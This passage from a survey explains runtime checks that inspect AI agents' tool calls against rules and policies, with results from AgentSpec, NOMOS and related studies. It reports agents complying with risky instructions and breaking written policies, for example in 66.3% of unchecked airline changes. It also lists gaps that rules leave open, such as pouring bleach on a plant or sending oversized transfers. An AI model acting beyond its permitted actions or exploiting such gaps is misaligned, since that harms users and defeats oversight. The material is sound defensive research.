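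Several agent systems use a simpler method, adding a point when a memory helps and subtracting one when it fails. But a memory that is wrong a quarter of the time still gains an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points per use, so its score keeps rising. A system meant to detect a rise in failures from 5% to 25% should count a failure about seven times as much as a success. The score then falls by an average of one point per use once the memory is out of date and fails 25% of the time.

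Zhou and colleagues tracked 156 stale memories across five language models. Two point-counting methods left about half of them in use at the end, compared with 2% for a method that weighted failures properly. The average delay was about 4,000 uses with the point-counting methods and 67 with the weighted method.

Caution can also lower accuracy. In a history of real changes to Wikidata, a public database, most changes were small. On this data, the point counters served more outdated answers but were 3.5 percentage points more accurate overall, because the stored answers were usually still better than the models' own reasoning.

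The experiments used open models with up to 8 billion parameters and a verifier that never made mistakes. A memory such as "this folder is safe to delete" is harder to audit because an agent can't test it by deleting the folder 21 times. While the agent obeys a prohibition, it gets no evidence about whether the prohibition is correct.

### A check before every tool call

A tool call is the text with which an agent asks other software to act, for example to send money to a certain account. A program can read the call before it runs and compare it with written rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. One of their examples concerns bank transfers:

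```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here an attempt to transfer money. The check is a condition that a short piece of ordinary code evaluates, and "!" means "not". If the recipient is not a family member, the program pauses the transfer and asks the user. Otherwise the transfer goes through. A rule with several conditions applies only if all of them are true.

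A rule can also stop the task, carry out a fixed action, or prompt the model to reconsider. In the last case, the code enforces only a pause, and the model still chooses the next action.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files or installing untrusted software. The agent complied with 422 of them by writing a program. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%, according to the sum of the results for each category. The paper's claim of over 90% holds if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the requested flaw, which makes the total 333 of 364.

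The researchers also tested a simulated household robot. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, and with rules it completed none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with rules. In eight driving scenarios that had led to traffic violations, a car with rules always obeyed the law.

These results are good, but Wang and colleagues wrote the coding agent's rules from the same risk descriptions that defined the test. Such tests show that the code does what its designers meant, but they don't show that the rules cover new dangers. *ToolGuardian* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own evaluation, in which a set of logical rules judged all 20 scenarios correctly. Its designers developed the rules and scenarios together. A simpler program and a language model also got all 20 right, so the test was too easy to separate the methods.

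In a harder test, Wang and colleagues had the language model o1 write rules from a few examples, then tried them on cases o1 hadn't seen. For the household robot, about 96% of what the rules flagged was dangerous, but they caught only 71% of the dangers. In driving, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

### Turning a company's policy into checks

Most organisations already have written policies, so translating them automatically would save work. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a system that does this. It is an October 2026 preprint by employees of a company called Corners.

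A language model first turns each sentence of the policy into candidate rules. It must choose their conditions from a fixed list that people prepared, with code for each condition. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights when the booking is in basic economy. Ordinary software then repairs or rejects faulty candidates. When the agent is running, the check uses only facts from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule that requires approval by claiming to have it.

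Yu and colleagues tested the rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with written policies. The table counts calls that changed data, such as cancelling a booking:

| | Airline, no check | Airline, with check | Retail, no check | Retail, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke the policy | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Share that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |

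The check does not seem to have blocked much useful work. In the airline tasks, the agent made only a third as many changes with the check, but the number of permitted changes went from 119 to 113, and task success improved. In retail, permitted changes rose from 423 to 542, and task success did not fall.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that checks can improve an agent's work, using small pieces of code that inspect a tool call and the database. Yu and colleagues report that four such checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. In these tasks, a forbidden change silently leaves the database in a wrong state, and the agent then can't complete the task. Shielded agents, which learned faster, also benefited from avoiding irreversible mistakes.

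The raw translations were much less reliable than the final rules. The language model produced 79 candidates for the airline (many of them duplicates), and 37% had a structural fault. The share in retail was 13%. Some of the faults would have made the agent useless:

- A sentence about authenticating users first became a rule that blocked *every* tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authentication.
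- A rule about asking for confirmation also covered eight tools that change nothing, so that the agent would have needed permission to look up a flight.

Software can find such faults by comparing a rule with the list of tools, but this comparison can't detect a working rule that has the wrong meaning. In a test with a telephone company's policy, one sentence required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the translated rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

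Some faults can pass both tests, such as two rules that are harmless alone but block each other's way out. Yu and colleagues also say that their structural checks don't show whether a condition means the same as the sentence it came from.

### Harmless actions and lost time

A check that blocks too much can make an agent useless, and the rate of false blocks varies widely. Wang and colleagues' rules flagged 333 programs, and people who read them found that 58, about one in six, were harmless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites another study in which formal monitors raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs.

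Yu and colleagues describe a typical case in which a banking rule allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or already paid. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill, the rule blocks an ordinary payment. On simulated banking tasks, the check lowered the success rate from 79.2% to 70.8%, but this could be chance because there were only 16 tasks. On tasks in a simulated office chat, a broader version of a single rule lowered the success rate from 57.1% to 14.3%.

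Designers can let the program ask a person instead of blocking an action outright. Asking also takes time, so *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts a needless request for clarification as a false alarm, just like a needless block.

The checks are fast if they don't involve a language model. Yu and colleagues' rules take microseconds, but the simulations took 74% longer when a language model read the conversation before every change instead. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports less than 10 milliseconds per task for its fixed checks and 1.2 seconds for each judgement by a language model. *VIGIL* takes 4.4 seconds per task, but 92.5% of that time is spent on a single translation of the written rules, which a system could store and reuse.

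### From "do not delete this table" to "do not cause harm"

A program can enforce a rule against deleting a table by reading the command. *AgentWall* (2026), a filter for agents on a user's own computer, blocks the database command "DROP TABLE users", which deletes the table, and asks for approval before allowing "DELETE FROM users", which empties it. Each decision takes 0.2 milliseconds on average.

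Even here, the rule has to cover every command that would destroy the data, and the right response depends on the command. In one of *AgentWall*'s tests, the filter blocked a command to delete a temporary folder when it should only have asked the user.

"Do not cause harm" is about what happens *after* the command. In the notation of an MDP, a program would have to block action a in state s if

$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,H(s') > \varepsilon$$

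P gives the probability of each possible result s′, H measures how harmful that result would be, and ε is the most harm the designers accept. Somebody has to supply all three. For a small grid, designers can compute P from a model and set H to 1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. For an office agent, the harm in deleting a table depends on facts that the command doesn't contain, such as whether there is a backup and whether anyone still needs the data. If a customer has asked the company to erase her records, keeping the table could be the harmful choice.

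Designers therefore replace a broadly defined harm with a narrower condition that a program can test. To prevent property damage, Wang and colleagues stop the household robot from pouring a liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that may get wet. This keeps water off a laptop and lets the robot water a houseplant. But it stops the robot from filling a bucket if nobody put buckets on the list, and it lets the robot pour bleach on the houseplant, because the rule checks the target and not the liquid. The bank transfer rule has a similar gap, since it would let the agent send a family member a hundred times the intended amount.

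Each gap is easy to close once somebody notices it, but every new condition needs its own code and facts. The wording of a policy can also be ambiguous. For example, the airline policy requires the user to confirm changes. If each change needs its own confirmation, 66.3% of the unchecked agent's changes broke the policy, compared with 36.8% if one confirmation can cover several changes.

A language model can judge harms that nobody has listed. *Agent-Sentry* uses fixed checks for most decisions and passes only 3.1% of decisions to a language model, which keeps the average delay below a tenth of a second per task. The judging model can stop an action, so its verdict is enforced. But its criteria are hidden in its weights, and it may miss the same harms as the agent.

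Gallego points out that it's often easier to recognise a harmful action than to write a rule against it. A reviewer who sees that a customer's data are gone can raise a danger signal without knowing which step was wrong. The agent could then propose a narrow rule, and a system like Yu and colleagues' could turn it into a check. Neither paper tests this combination, and a customer's data would still have to be lost once before the rule was written.
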